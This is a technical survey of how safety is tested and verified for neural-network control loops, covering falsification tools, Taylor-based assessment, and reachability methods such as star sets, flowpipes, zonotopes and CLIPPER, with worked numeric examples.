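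*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's separate category for such tools, in which eight took part. In one benchmark, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet, and the search may vary the reference position that the magnet has to follow. Whenever the position error exceeds a small tolerance, the controller must bring it back within the tolerance in at most two time units and keep it there for one more. In another benchmark, a recurrent network, which has internal memory, controls a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run.

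The tools differ mainly in what guides the search. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximate model, then checks any failure against the original. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the inputs, rewarding it according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. ATheNA combines the margin with hints from engineers who have studied the model. For the magnet, the hint is to make the reference position as low as possible at 20 seconds, and it gets 80% of the weight. Participants submit the inputs that caused each violation, and an organiser rechecks them. Rechecking catches mistakes, but ruling out numerical error would require a validated simulation.

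An older idea is to learn how a trajectory responds when its starting point moves. In 2020, Goyal and Duggirala, in *NeuralExplorer*, wrote ξ(x, t) for the state at time t of a trajectory from x, and defined its sensitivity to a shift v of the starting point as

Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t).

Inverse sensitivity gives the shift in the starting point that would move the state at time t by a desired amount. In the two-variable loop, a run from x2 = 0.6 peaks at 1.5. Raising the starting x2 by v raises the peak by 2.5v, so a peak of 2.1 requires v = 0.24 and a start at 0.84. One correction is enough because the equations are linear.

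In a nonlinear loop, the response depends on the state, and there is usually no formula for it. Goyal and Duggirala trained a neural network to approximate inverse sensitivity, typically from 30 or 50 simulated trajectories. Any later part of a trajectory is itself a trajectory, so these runs supply many training examples. The search picks a target inside the unsafe set and simulates a run from a random start. It then uses the network to estimate how to shift the start, and repeats. On two plants with neural controllers, a car climbing a hill and a quadrotor, five rounds reduced the distance to the target to between 2 and 13% of its initial value. On some other systems, up to 31% of the distance remained.

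In one comparison, the method found a violation in 2.5 seconds, while S-TaLiRo, a standard falsification tool, took 11 or 121 seconds depending on its settings. The 2.5 seconds exclude training, which took 10 to 115 minutes per system, and S-TaLiRo was faster on some other examples. The method is more useful when an engineer wants to try many targets on one system, because the trained network can be reused. Errors in that network can slow the search but cannot create a false violation, because the search simulates the actual loop before reporting one.

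In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) use reachability to decide where to search. Usually the neural network is the controller, but here it models the plant in discrete time, and the controller is ordinary program code with branches. A program with four branches can follow about a million branch sequences in ten steps, too many to search one by one.

RampoNN first computes the range of control signals that each branch can produce. It then explores the tree of branch sequences and bounds the margin of all trajectories that begin with the same branches. If the lower bound is positive, the whole subtree is safe and RampoNN discards it. If the upper bound is negative, every trajectory in the subtree violates the requirement. Otherwise RampoNN extends the sequence by another step. S-TaLiRo then searches the sequences that remain uncertain.

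Tsujio and colleagues report that this reduced the time needed to find vulnerabilities in a water tank and a car engine by up to 98.27%. S-TaLiRo without guidance reached the three-hour limit without finding the violations that occur deep in the tree. A version of RampoNN built on ReLU networks did too, because its bounds were too loose to discard much. The full version uses networks whose neurons compute Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound. For the largest of these engine models, the computed enclosure still had about 20 times the volume of the box that random samples filled. (The paper's text gives the excess as 19%, but its table gives 1,901%, which fits the volumes listed there.) For a ReLU network with the same layers, the ratio was about 18,700.

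Tsujio and colleagues also used the tool to debug an engine controller. It found a violation of the speed limit in 40 seconds. After they added a safety mode to the code, the tool took about a minute to find a new violation in the switch to that mode. They corrected the switch, and a 17-minute run found no more violations. That run does not prove the controller safe, because S-TaLiRo had to search a few uncertain sequences and a random search can miss violations. The experiments also do not show how well the approach works for neural controllers, since they did not include any.

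### The case against sampling

Evans and Armellin (2026) argue in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* that random testing, or Monte Carlo simulation, is unsuitable for safety verification. Covering a large state space takes many runs, which often miss edge cases, and no number of runs can test all the states between the samples. They consider this especially serious for neural networks, because tiny input changes are known to produce unexpected outputs.

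Evans and Armellin instead start from one trajectory and expand the loop's behaviour around it as a Taylor polynomial in the deviations of the initial state. They then derive a polynomial for a quantity of interest at a particular event, such as the distance at closest approach. Suppose this polynomial is 1 + 0.3d + 0.1d², where d is a deviation scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The quantity must then lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The true range is 0.8 to 1.4, so the bound is a little loose, but it covers all the starting states at once. A polynomial is accurate only near its centre, so the method splits the initial set wherever the estimated error is too large. With the fourth-order polynomials they use, halving a domain divides the error bound by 32.

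The method was tested on two spacecraft controllers. The first steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous from a starting position that may be off by 55 metres in one direction and 150 in the other. The tolerances at closest approach were 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second. The method produced 35 subdomains and could not accept five of them, so it assessed 92.2% of the initial set as safe.

The second controller steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars, and the spacecraft must not be going too fast when it enters Mars's sphere of influence. The method needed 478 subdomains and classified a large part of the initial set as unsafe. Even a tiny deviation from the planned start in certain directions put the spacecraft in an unsafe subdomain. Evans and Armellin suggest that such a controller may need retraining. Random runs could also have shown a high failure rate, but the map of subdomains shows which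 starting errors are dangerous as well.

"Safe" means less here than in a sound proof. Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomial's error by fitting a curve to the size of its known terms and extrapolating to the next one, which is plausible but gives no guaranteed bound. Their conditions cover a single event on each trajectory, so meeting them doesn't show that the spacecraft avoids danger at other times. The method also needs a smooth network, which rules out ReLU. They set the speed limit for the Mars flight using a Monte Carlo simulation, taking the highest speed in 10,000 optimal trajectories, 296.25 metres per second, and adding 10%. This doesn't undermine the method, since any assessment needs a limit from somewhere, but it shows that sampling is still useful to them.

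Their objection defeats any claim that random runs prove no initial state fails. It has less force against the statistical bound, which does not rule out every failure and can still be used for systems too large for a proof. Both of their studies varied only the starting position, which has two variables in the first and three in the second. Halving a set once along each of 12 variables already produces 4,096 pieces, while 10,000 safe runs give the same bound with 12 variables as with two.

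*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) makes this trade explicitly for systems with random disturbances. It trains a controller together with a certificate, a function that guarantees a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely if it meets certain conditions at every state. Checking the conditions everywhere requires dividing up the state space. For high-dimensional systems, the paper instead checks them at randomly sampled states. The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable probability that a randomly drawn state violates the conditions. This guarantee is weaker because the minimum probability of success holds only if no state violates the conditions, and some states still may.

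## How all trajectories are enclosed over a bounded time

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes an enclosure of every trajectory the control loop can follow from them, whereas a simulation follows one trajectory at a time. Because the control input stays fixed within each control period, an analysis tool can take one period at a time and analyze the network first, then the plant.

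### One control period

Let X be a set that contains every state the loop can be in when the period begins. For the first period, X is the set of initial states X0. The tool then takes four steps:

1. It encloses the network's outputs over X, which gives a set of possible control inputs.
2. It encloses the plant's motion from X under those inputs, for every moment of the period and not only for its end. The result is one piece of the reach tube.
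3. It tests whether this piece overlaps the unsafe set B.
4. It takes the enclosure of the states at the end of the period as the new X and starts again.

Every step keeps all the states that the loop can reach, so if no piece overlaps B up to the horizon T, the model is safe up to T.

A loop with one state variable is simple enough to work out exactly. The plant is dx/dt = u, and two ReLU neurons compute u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which equals −x. The period is 0.5 and x starts anywhere in [1, 2]. Write the initial state as x = 1.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. Since x is positive for all these states, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so u = −(1.5 + 0.5a). The controller holds this value, and the plant follows

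x(t) = (1.5 + 0.5a)(1 − t).

At t = 0.5 this is 0.75 + 0.25a, so x is in [0.5, 1] at the end of the period. During the period, x covers [0.5, 2]. If B consists of all states with x ≤ 0.4, the loop is safe for this period. The next period starts from [0.5, 1].

The coefficient a links each control input to the state that caused it. If the tool stored only the two ranges, x in [1, 2] and u in [−2, −1], it would have to allow for x = 1 together with u = −2, although the network never outputs −2 there. The computed set at the end of the period would then be [0, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true set and overlaps B. Such errors can also build up from one period to the next.

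### Star sets and the network

A star set is a general way of keeping such ties. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, define it by a centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm, and linear constraints on m coefficients. It contains all points

x = c + a1 v1 + ... + am vm

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. In the example, the centre is 1.5, the only basis vector is 0.5, and the constraints are −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

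Star sets suit ReLU networks because both operations that a layer requires take little computation. Multiplying by the weights W and adding the constants b changes the centre c to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting the set along a plane only adds a constraint. To keep the part of the example with x ≥ 1.2, the tool adds a ≥ −0.6. Checking whether a star is empty, or finding the range of one variable over it, means solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly.

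In the exact method, the tool goes through each layer neuron by neuron and finds the range of z, the weighted sum that enters the neuron's ReLU. If z is never negative, the star stays unchanged. If z is never positive, the tool sets the neuron's coordinate to zero. If z can have either sign, the tool splits the star into a part with z ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and a part with z < 0, where it sets the coordinate to zero. It then processes the two parts separately, so N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars. Antal and colleagues treat other piecewise linear activation functions in the same way, including the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

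The actual number of stars can be far lower. If x in the example may lie anywhere in [−1, 3], splitting on the first neuron also determines the state of the second, since x and −x have opposite signs, so there are two stars instead of four. Jiang's thermostat network has two hidden layers of ten neurons, and within one mode its only varying input is the temperature. Each neuron in the first layer switches at no more than one temperature, so that layer cuts the temperature range into at most 11 pieces. The second layer cuts each of those into at most 11 smaller pieces, which gives at most 121 stars instead of 2^20, or over a million. This bound does not apply to networks that take many state variables as input.

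The alternative is to keep a single star and allow some false outputs. If a neuron's z lies between L < 0 and H > 0, the tool introduces a new coefficient y for the neuron's output and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ H(z − L)/(H − L).

These constraints describe a triangle between the bent graph of the ReLU and the straight line joining its ends. For z = x in [−1, 3], the upper bound is y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. Each undecided neuron adds one coefficient and three constraints to the description of the set, whereas in the exact method it may double the number of sets. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies the same triangle to image networks, with one new coefficient for each pixel at which a split could occur.

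How much the relaxation widens the final enclosure depends on how the next step combines the state and the control input. With both neurons of the example relaxed over [−1, 3], the control input at x = 0 may be anything from −0.75 to 0.75, although its true value is 0. The enclosure at the end of the period is still [−0.5, 1.5], exactly the true set. The false inputs occur at states in the middle of the range, and the star links them to those states, so they don't widen the enclosure. If only the ranges of x and u were kept, the enclosure at the end of the period would be [−2.5, 3.5].

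Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, measured the trade-off on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One of their properties holds for 42 of the networks. The exact star method settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, while Reluplex took 28,454. The triangle method took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29 networks. Zonotopes, which are simpler sets with parallel opposite sides, took 3 seconds and proved it for two. They fit the ReLU's bend less closely, since the smallest parallelogram around it has twice the area of the triangle. ReluVal, the exact verifier that Clavière and colleagues used in their closed-loop study, was faster than the exact star method and settled all 45 cases in 416 seconds. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports that the exact star method is still often infeasible for very large networks, and describes a version that users can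 make even looser than the triangle.

Many current verifiers store no sets inside the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them computes two linear functions of the network's input, one never above the output and one never below it. For a ReLU on [−1, 3], the upper line is again 3(x + 1)/4, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works as the lower one. A linear function over a box is smallest at one of the corners, so the final bound is easy to compute. If the bound is too loose, the verifier divides the box and tries again, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

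The same program can bound a formula that contains both the network and the plant if the plant moves in discrete steps. In the tutorial's reachability example, a network gives the rate of change, and the next state is x + 0.1 × network(x). For a plant that moves continuously, the tool must also account for the motion between readings.

### Following the plant through the period

If the plant's equations are linear, dx/dt = Ax, its state at time t is e^(At) x(0), where e^(At) is the matrix exponential. A control input that is held constant can be included as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. The tool can therefore compute the exact image of a star or a polytope (a flat-sided set) at any chosen time.

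A safety proof must also cover all the moments in between. In the two-variable loop, for example, a straight line between the states at t = 0 and t = 1.5 would miss the peak that x1 reaches between those times.

Flowpipe construction solves this by dividing time into short steps of length h. Jiang describes a standard version. The tool takes the set at the beginning and the end of the first step and forms their convex hull, the smallest set without dents or gaps that contains both. It then expands the hull in every direction by

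(e^(h‖A‖) − 1 − h‖A‖) r.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and r is the greatest distance of any initial state from the origin. This expansion is at least as large as the gap between any trajectory and the straight line connecting its endpoints, so the expanded hull encloses the whole first step. Multiplying the expanded hull by e^(hA) gives a segment for the second step, and so on.

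For the two-variable loop, ‖A‖ is about 10.2. With r = 1, a step of 0.1 requires an expansion of 0.76, which is too large for a useful check against a limit of 2. A step of 0.01 requires an expansion of only 0.0054, but the tool then has to compute ten times as many segments. These steps are independent of the control period, and a tool may take many between two readings.

Nonlinear equations usually have no formula for their solution, so most tools use Taylor models. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* describes a Taylor model as a polynomial together with a worst-case error bound. The polynomial is in time and in the coefficients that describe the initial set, so it preserves the dependencies between variables. The error bound covers everything the polynomial leaves out.

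Suppose the plant in the scalar example were dx/dt = u + x²/10, with the same controller and initial set. The tool might guess that the trajectory from the initial state x0 = 1.5 + 0.5a is x0(1 − t) plus an error between 0 and 0.3. Under this guess, x never exceeds 2.3, so x²/10 is at most 0.529. Over half a unit of time, this term adds at most 0.265 to x, which is within the guessed 0.3. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true trajectories stay within the guessed bounds, so x is in [0.5, 1.3] at the end of the period.

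Adding the term x0²(1 − (1 − t)³)/30 to the polynomial accounts for most of the effect of x² and reduces the error bound to 0.04. The enclosure at the end of the period is now [0.529, 1.157], while the true set is about [0.530, 1.127]. Higher-order polynomials leave less error to bound, but the tool must carry more terms through every operation.

### Jiang's thermostat and reactor

Jiang's thesis combines the exact star method for the network with flowpipes for a linear plant. The plant follows dx/dt = Ax + h, where the network sets the constant h to one of several permitted values. The hidden layers use ReLU, and the output layer uses a staircase function that rounds to the nearest permitted value. For the thermostat, the permitted values are 0 and 15, so the function rounds any value below 7.5 to 0, which turns the heater off.

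At each reading, the algorithm takes the range of every state variable, adds the current mode, and passes the resulting star through the network. It finds the smallest and largest values of each output star, rounds both, and continues with every permitted value in that range. Each of these values starts its own flowpipe, so the analysis can branch at every reading.

Jiang limits the accumulation of error by mapping the original initial set forward with the matrix exponential and starting the next flowpipe from this exact image. Starting from the last segment of the previous flowpipe would carry over the safety margin from the expansion, as well as states from just before or after the reading. The algorithm uses that larger segment only as the network's input, which is sound but may cause extra branches.

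Jiang argues that this restart and the exact analysis of the network keep the error minimal. That is fair for the hidden layers and for the motion within one mode, but the algorithm loses much of the precision at the staircase. When an output star extends on both sides of 7.5, the algorithm does not divide the states between the two modes. It could do so by cutting the star at 7.5, which takes one more linear constraint, and passing each mode only the states whose outputs fall on its side. Later in 2023, Antal and colleagues, from the same university, described a split of this kind for step functions.

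The thermostat network matched the original switching rule on 98.4% of test samples, but its enclosure crosses the lower temperature limit, so the analysis did not prove it safe. The second benchmark, a simplified nuclear reactor, shows the problem with branching more clearly. Without a cooling rod, the temperature follows dx/dt = 0.1x − 50. Inserting one of two rods replaces the 50 with 56 or 60. The rule is to insert a rod at 550 °C, withdraw it at 510 °C, and then leave it out for at least 20 time units. Jiang trained a network with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons on two million samples of this rule, and it reached 92.45% accuracy. The network reads the state once per time unit, and the analysis covers 17 units from starting temperatures between 510 and 520 °C. Temperatures of 500 °C or below and 560 °C or above count as unsafe.

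The enclosure has a single branch for the first ten periods. By then, according to the equation, the coolest start has reached 527 °C and the hottest 554 °C. The controller would insert a rod only for states at the hot end, but the algorithm now carries the full range forward with no rod, with the first rod and with the second. Without a rod, the hot end rises above 560 °C within one time unit, and with the second rod left in, the cold end falls below 500 °C after about three. The controller's rule permits neither, and the sampled runs all stayed safe, but the enclosure entered both unsafe regions and had 38 branches by the end. Jiang calls the result inconclusive and suggests analysing this system over a shorter horizon.

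The thesis also compares ways of storing the plant's states: boxes, polytopes described by their faces, and polytopes described by their corners. The run times are averages over 100 runs, and the area is that of the flowpipe in a plot of temperature against time:

| Benchmark | Sets | Run time (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Boxes | 0.88 | 11.1 |
| Thermostat | Polytopes, by faces | 4.43 | 10.5 |
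| Thermostat | Polytopes, by corners | 2.54 | 6.8 |
| Reactor | Boxes | 6.97 | 8,227 |
| Reactor | Polytopes, by corners | 93.4 | 8,088 |

For the thermostat, storing corners took almost three times as long as using boxes but reduced the enclosure's area by 38%. For the reactor, it took 13 times as long and reduced the area by less than 2%, presumably because most of the excess comes from the branches, which a better shape does not remove. The reduction was much larger for the two clocks that record when each rod was last in use, with the area falling from 49 to 5.8 in a plot of one clock against time. These areas can only be used to compare the enclosures with one another, since nobody knows the size of the true reachable set.

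Polytopes described by their faces failed on the reactor because of numerical inaccuracies. All the experiments used floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation, so a proof about the exact equations also has to bound the rounding errors.

### From polyhedra to stars

The method was first developed for neural networks that were not connected to a plant. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proved that a ReLU layer maps a union of polyhedra to another union of polyhedra, so a program can compute the exact output set layer by layer. A 2018 follow-up added a discrete-time linear plant, with the network as its controller. According to Jiang, it replaced the union of possible control inputs with its convex hull at every step. This worked for small networks and plants with few variables, but the error grew quickly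 when the initial set was large.

Polyhedra are also slow to propagate through a layer because the program must repeatedly convert between their faces and corners, which stars avoid. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the exact star method was over 70 times faster than the same group's polyhedron method on the ACAS Xu networks. For closed loops, Tran and colleagues consider it just as important that stars preserve the relationship between state and control input, which the polyhedron method lost.

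Two tools from 2019, Verisig and ReachNN, used other methods and could handle nonlinear plants. Verisig works with sigmoid networks, whose neurons output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of max(0, z). The sigmoid solves a differential equation: if y starts at 1/2 and follows dy/ds = z y(1 − y), then y equals σ(z) at s = 1. Verisig uses this to rewrite the network as a hybrid system, combines it with the plant, and analyzes the whole loop with Flow*, an existing Taylor-model tool. ReachNN approximates the network by a polynomial and bounds the difference, which works for ReLU, sigmoid and mixed networks. Its successor, ReachNN*, moved the error analysis to graphics processors and retrained controllers to respond less steeply, and ran 7 to 422 times faster.

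NNV brought several of these set types together in 2020. For ReLU controllers and linear plants in discrete time, it can compute the exact reachable sets and all initial states that lead to a violation. For nonlinear plants, it combines stars for the network with zonotopes for the plant, which gives an enclosure. Tran and colleagues tested both methods on a neural cruise controller for a car following another that suddenly brakes. With a linear plant, they proved the controller safe for five seconds when the leading car's initial speed was 29 to 30 m/s, and found it unsafe when that speed was below 27 m/s.

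They then added a small friction term and analysed the plant in continuous time. The controller was now unsafe for every range of starting speeds they tried, which Tran and colleagues call surprising. At 30 m/s, the friction changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s². NNV reports a system as unsafe in this mode only after a simulation has found a violation, so a loose enclosure cannot explain the result. The exact analysis of the linear model therefore could not replace an analysis of the nonlinear one. The nonlinear analysis took 346 seconds for the 29 to 30 m/s case, compared with under 10 for the linear plant.

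DeepNNC, a method from 2023, instead treats the loop as a black box. It uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the state at a chosen time can change as the initial state changes. In the scalar example, K is 0.5, and runs from 1 and 2 end at 0.5 and 1. The lower bound for any run that starts between 1 and 2 is the average of those two end states minus K times half the distance between the starts, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. This bound is exact here. When the bound is not exact, the tool adds runs where it is lowest. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, which introduced the method, reports that it was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN* and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0.

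DeepNNC is fast, but its results are closer to a careful extrapolation from simulations than to the enclosures of the other tools. It estimates K from the steepest slope between neighbouring runs, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. This estimate can be too small, because the network may respond more steeply somewhere between two runs. The paper states that the method is sound even if the user stops it early, but its proof requires a large enough K. The bounds also hold only at chosen moments, not between them.

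### What no algorithm can do

Jiang cites a 1998 result that reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it reaches a given state. Hybrid systems can simulate any computer program by storing its numbers in their continuous variables. An algorithm that decided reachability for all of them could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A tool can still prove that a particular system is safe.

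Checking an input-output property of a ReLU network is decidable, because its neurons can be on or off in only finitely many combinations. For any one combination the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether a violation exists. Finding a combination that contains a violation is harder, because the problem is NP-complete, as noted earlier. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and the ACAS Xu results show that networks with 300 neurons can be checked in practice.

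The closed loop makes the worst case worse because the network runs once per period, so K periods involve as many on-or-off decisions as a single network with K times as many neurons. For the thermostat's 20 neurons and 21 periods, that is 420 decisions. An exact analysis that carried every star forward could soon have too many to process. The usual remedy, which Jiang describes, is to replace all the stars at the end of a period with the smallest box that contains them. The next period then starts from a single simple set, but this discards the information about which values of the state variables occur together.

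## Why enclosures grow and how tools keep them tight

Losing track of which state and control values occur together can make a proof fail within three periods. In the earlier scalar loop, dx/dt = u with u = −x, the period is 0.5 and x starts in [1, 2]. This time the tool stores separate ranges for the state and the control input, and combines any value of one with any value of the other. If x lies in [p, q] at the start of a period, then u lies in [−q, −p], and the tool computes the range [p − 0.5q, q − 0.5p] for x at the end of the period.

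| Periods | Enclosure | True set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | [−1.5, 1.875] | [0.125, 0.25] |

The enclosure's width grows by half each period, while the true set's width halves. If the unsafe states are those with x below −1, the enclosure causes a false alarm in the third period, although no trajectory goes below zero. After ten periods, the enclosure is about 58 wide and the true set is less than 0.001 wide.

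Reading the state more often doesn't help. With a period of 0.1, the width grows by a tenth at each reading, and after the same 1.5 time units it is 4.2 instead of 3.4. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent readings also explain why most tools fail on the competition's cart-pole benchmark, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds that the requirement covers.

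### Lost dependence and wrapping

Using separate ranges for x and u loses the dependence between them, so the feedback that should shrink the set widens it. For a controller u = −kx, the enclosure's width grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5k per period, so stronger feedback makes the enclosure grow faster.

An enclosure can also grow without any controller, because of its shape. The trajectories of

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = −x1

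circle the origin, so a square of initial states turns without changing size. Suppose the tool can only store boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. After an eighth of a turn the square stands on one corner, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. The next eighth of a turn rotates this larger box, and the tool has to put another box around that. After a full turn the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This is the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse, and in the limit a full turn widens the box by a factor of e^(2π), about 535. The cart on a spring contains just this rotation, since its position and velocity go through a full turn in about 6.3 seconds. Its 20-second requirement therefore covers more than three turns.

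### Keeping later states tied to the initial state

Symbolic propagation preserves dependence by writing every later state as a function of the initial one. If the initial state is 1.5 + 0.5a, as before, the state after three periods is 0.1875 + 0.0625a, which is exactly the true set.

A real network is not so simple, but the same idea works with bounds. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's output always lies within 0.1 of −x. The tool then writes u = −x + 0.1b, where b is a new unknown between −1 and 1 for each period. After three periods,

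x = 0.1875 + 0.0625a + 0.0125b1 + 0.025b2 + 0.05b3,

so x lies between 0.0375 and 0.3375. The feedback halves each old error in every period, just as it halves the state, and the errors together never contribute more than 0.1.

CROWN-Reach works this way with nonlinear plants. Its network verifier bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state. A Taylor model already expresses the state as a polynomial in the initial state, so the tool can substitute that polynomial into the linear functions. In the example this gives u = −1.5 − 0.5a, plus an error of at most 0.1. The network bounds run on a graphics processor and scale to very large networks, while the Taylor models run on ordinary processors. The method is weakest when the network bends sharply over a wide set of states, because the gap between the two linear functions can then be large, and all of it enters the Taylor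 model as error.

Symbolic propagation also takes more computation with every control period, because each one adds new unknowns. Eventually the tool has to merge the small terms, which loses some of the dependence it was tracking. The tool can instead treat several periods as one large network, but that network soon becomes too big to analyze. Akinwande and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of a camera-based emergency braking controller that could join at most three periods this way and left 3,868 of 10,000 cells of the state space unresolved.

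### Sets that can bend or branch

A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients can each take any value between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can describe curved sets. This is useful for a car whose speed is 1.5 + 0.5a and whose heading has the cosine 0.5 + 0.5b. Its speed along the x-axis is the product

0.75 + 0.25a + 0.75b + 0.25ab.

A plain zonotope has to replace ab with a new independent coefficient, which allows speeds down to −0.5 even though the true speed is never negative. A polynomial zonotope keeps ab. Bounding each of its terms separately would still give −0.5, so the benefit comes in later steps, when terms that contain the same coefficients can cancel.

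CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Sums and products of these sets are exact, but a product of two polynomials with ten terms each can have 100 terms, so the tool must keep simplifying the sets. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that no polynomial zonotope of any degree matches the graph of a sigmoid exactly, so the tool has to replace the sigmoid with a polynomial and a guaranteed error bound.

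Nearly all tools use a Taylor polynomial for this purpose, but Xie and Alanwar argue that it is the wrong choice for wide sets. A Taylor polynomial fits best at one point, and raising its degree helps only within a certain distance of that point. The limit is the distance to the nearest complex number at which the function becomes infinite. For 1/(1 + 25x²) expanded around zero, it is 0.2. Over the interval from −1 to 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure of this function is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as its true range, and higher degrees make it wider. A Chebyshev polynomial fits the whole interval, and its degree-10 enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

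A sigmoid that switches sharply has the same problem. If it has the form σ(x/τ), the distance from the switching point to the nearest complex number where it blows up is πτ, which is 0.31 for τ = 0.1. No Taylor polynomial centred at the switching point can cover a set that extends much further than this, so the tool would have to split the set. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which can cover a width that grows in proportion to their degree. They report closed loops for which this change alone turned an inconclusive result into a proof. The change makes no difference if the dynamics are polynomial. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, both versions returned identical enclosures. Sine and cosine don't blow up at any complex number, so the gain for them is only a constant factor. The certificates are for discrete-time models.

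Hybrid zonotopes handle the branching of ReLU networks without being split. Linear equations link their coefficients, some of which can only be −1 or 1. A two-valued coefficient can select the "on" or "off" piece of a ReLU, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent the network's behaviour exactly.

This is attractive for recurrent controllers, which carry a memory h from one reading to the next. The memory acts as additional state, so the enclosure has to record which values of h occur with which values of x. A hybrid zonotope can do this exactly for a ReLU network and a linear plant in discrete time. With ten undecided neurons per reading, 20 readings add 200 two-valued coefficients, a manageable description of up to 2^200 pieces. But to check the set against the unsafe states, the tool has to solve a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must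 be whole numbers. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

### Splitting the initial set

A tool can also divide the initial set and analyse each part separately. If it splits [1, 2] at 1.5, every width in the interval analysis halves. After three periods the two enclosures reach down to −0.69 and −0.63 instead of −1.5, so the tool no longer raises a false alarm. But the widths still grow by 50% each period, and both enclosures cross −1 in the fourth period. To avoid a false alarm, the tool needs 29 equal parts for ten periods and 1,663 for twenty.

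With several state variables, the numbers of parts multiply. Sasaki and colleagues list how the competition's tools divided the initial sets:

| Benchmark | Tool | Division | Parts | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 824.7 |
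| Double pendulum, "less robust" | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67.3 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 | 1,024 | 3,465.8 |

Run time depends on more than the number of parts. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many parts as JuliaReach and was still 12 times faster. The parts are independent, so a tool can analyse them in parallel, as CROWN-Reach does.

The choice of variables to split also matters. Six of the quadrotor's variables start with some uncertainty, and CROWN-Reach split only four of them. Splitting each of the six into eight intervals would have produced 262,144 parts. Using a more expressive set can take less computation than using many simple ones. For example, CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved the quadrotor's requirement in 33 seconds.

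### CLIPPER: plant and network in one graph

In the competition, the users of CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach fixed these divisions in advance. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, searches for useful splits while it runs and can split at any time step. It works on discrete-time models.

The tool unrolls the loop over the whole horizon into a single graph, which contains a copy of the network for every time step and the nonlinear terms of the plant. Open-loop verifiers can already pass linear bounds through such a graph, but only if it uses operations from a fixed, simple set. CLIPPER extends them to plant terms that combine several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading.

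To bound such a term, the tool computes lower and upper values on a grid of points. These values are chosen so that interpolating between them encloses the term. The tool then takes a plane with any slope and lowers it until it lies below all the lower values, and raises another until it lies above all the upper ones. Every slope gives a correct bound, so the tool can adjust the slopes step by step to tighten the bounds.

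For x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4, and the lower values are 0.25 less. With a single slope of 2, the bounds are 2x − 1.25 and 2x, which are 1.25 apart. If the tool splits the range at 1 and uses slopes of 1 and 3 for the two halves, the bounds are 0.25 apart in each half.

The main algorithm is branch and bound, as in open-loop verifiers:

1. Put the whole set of initial states and disturbances on a list as one subproblem.
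2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute linear bounds through the graph.
3. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the subproblem. If the search finds an actual counterexample, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, make the best one, and put both halves on the list.

The requirement holds once the list is empty. A split divides either the range of a state variable at some time step or the input range of a neuron. For a ReLU, splitting the input range can separate "on" from "off". After splitting a state variable's range in the middle of the horizon, the tool recomputes the later ranges for each half, because each half allows only some of the later states.

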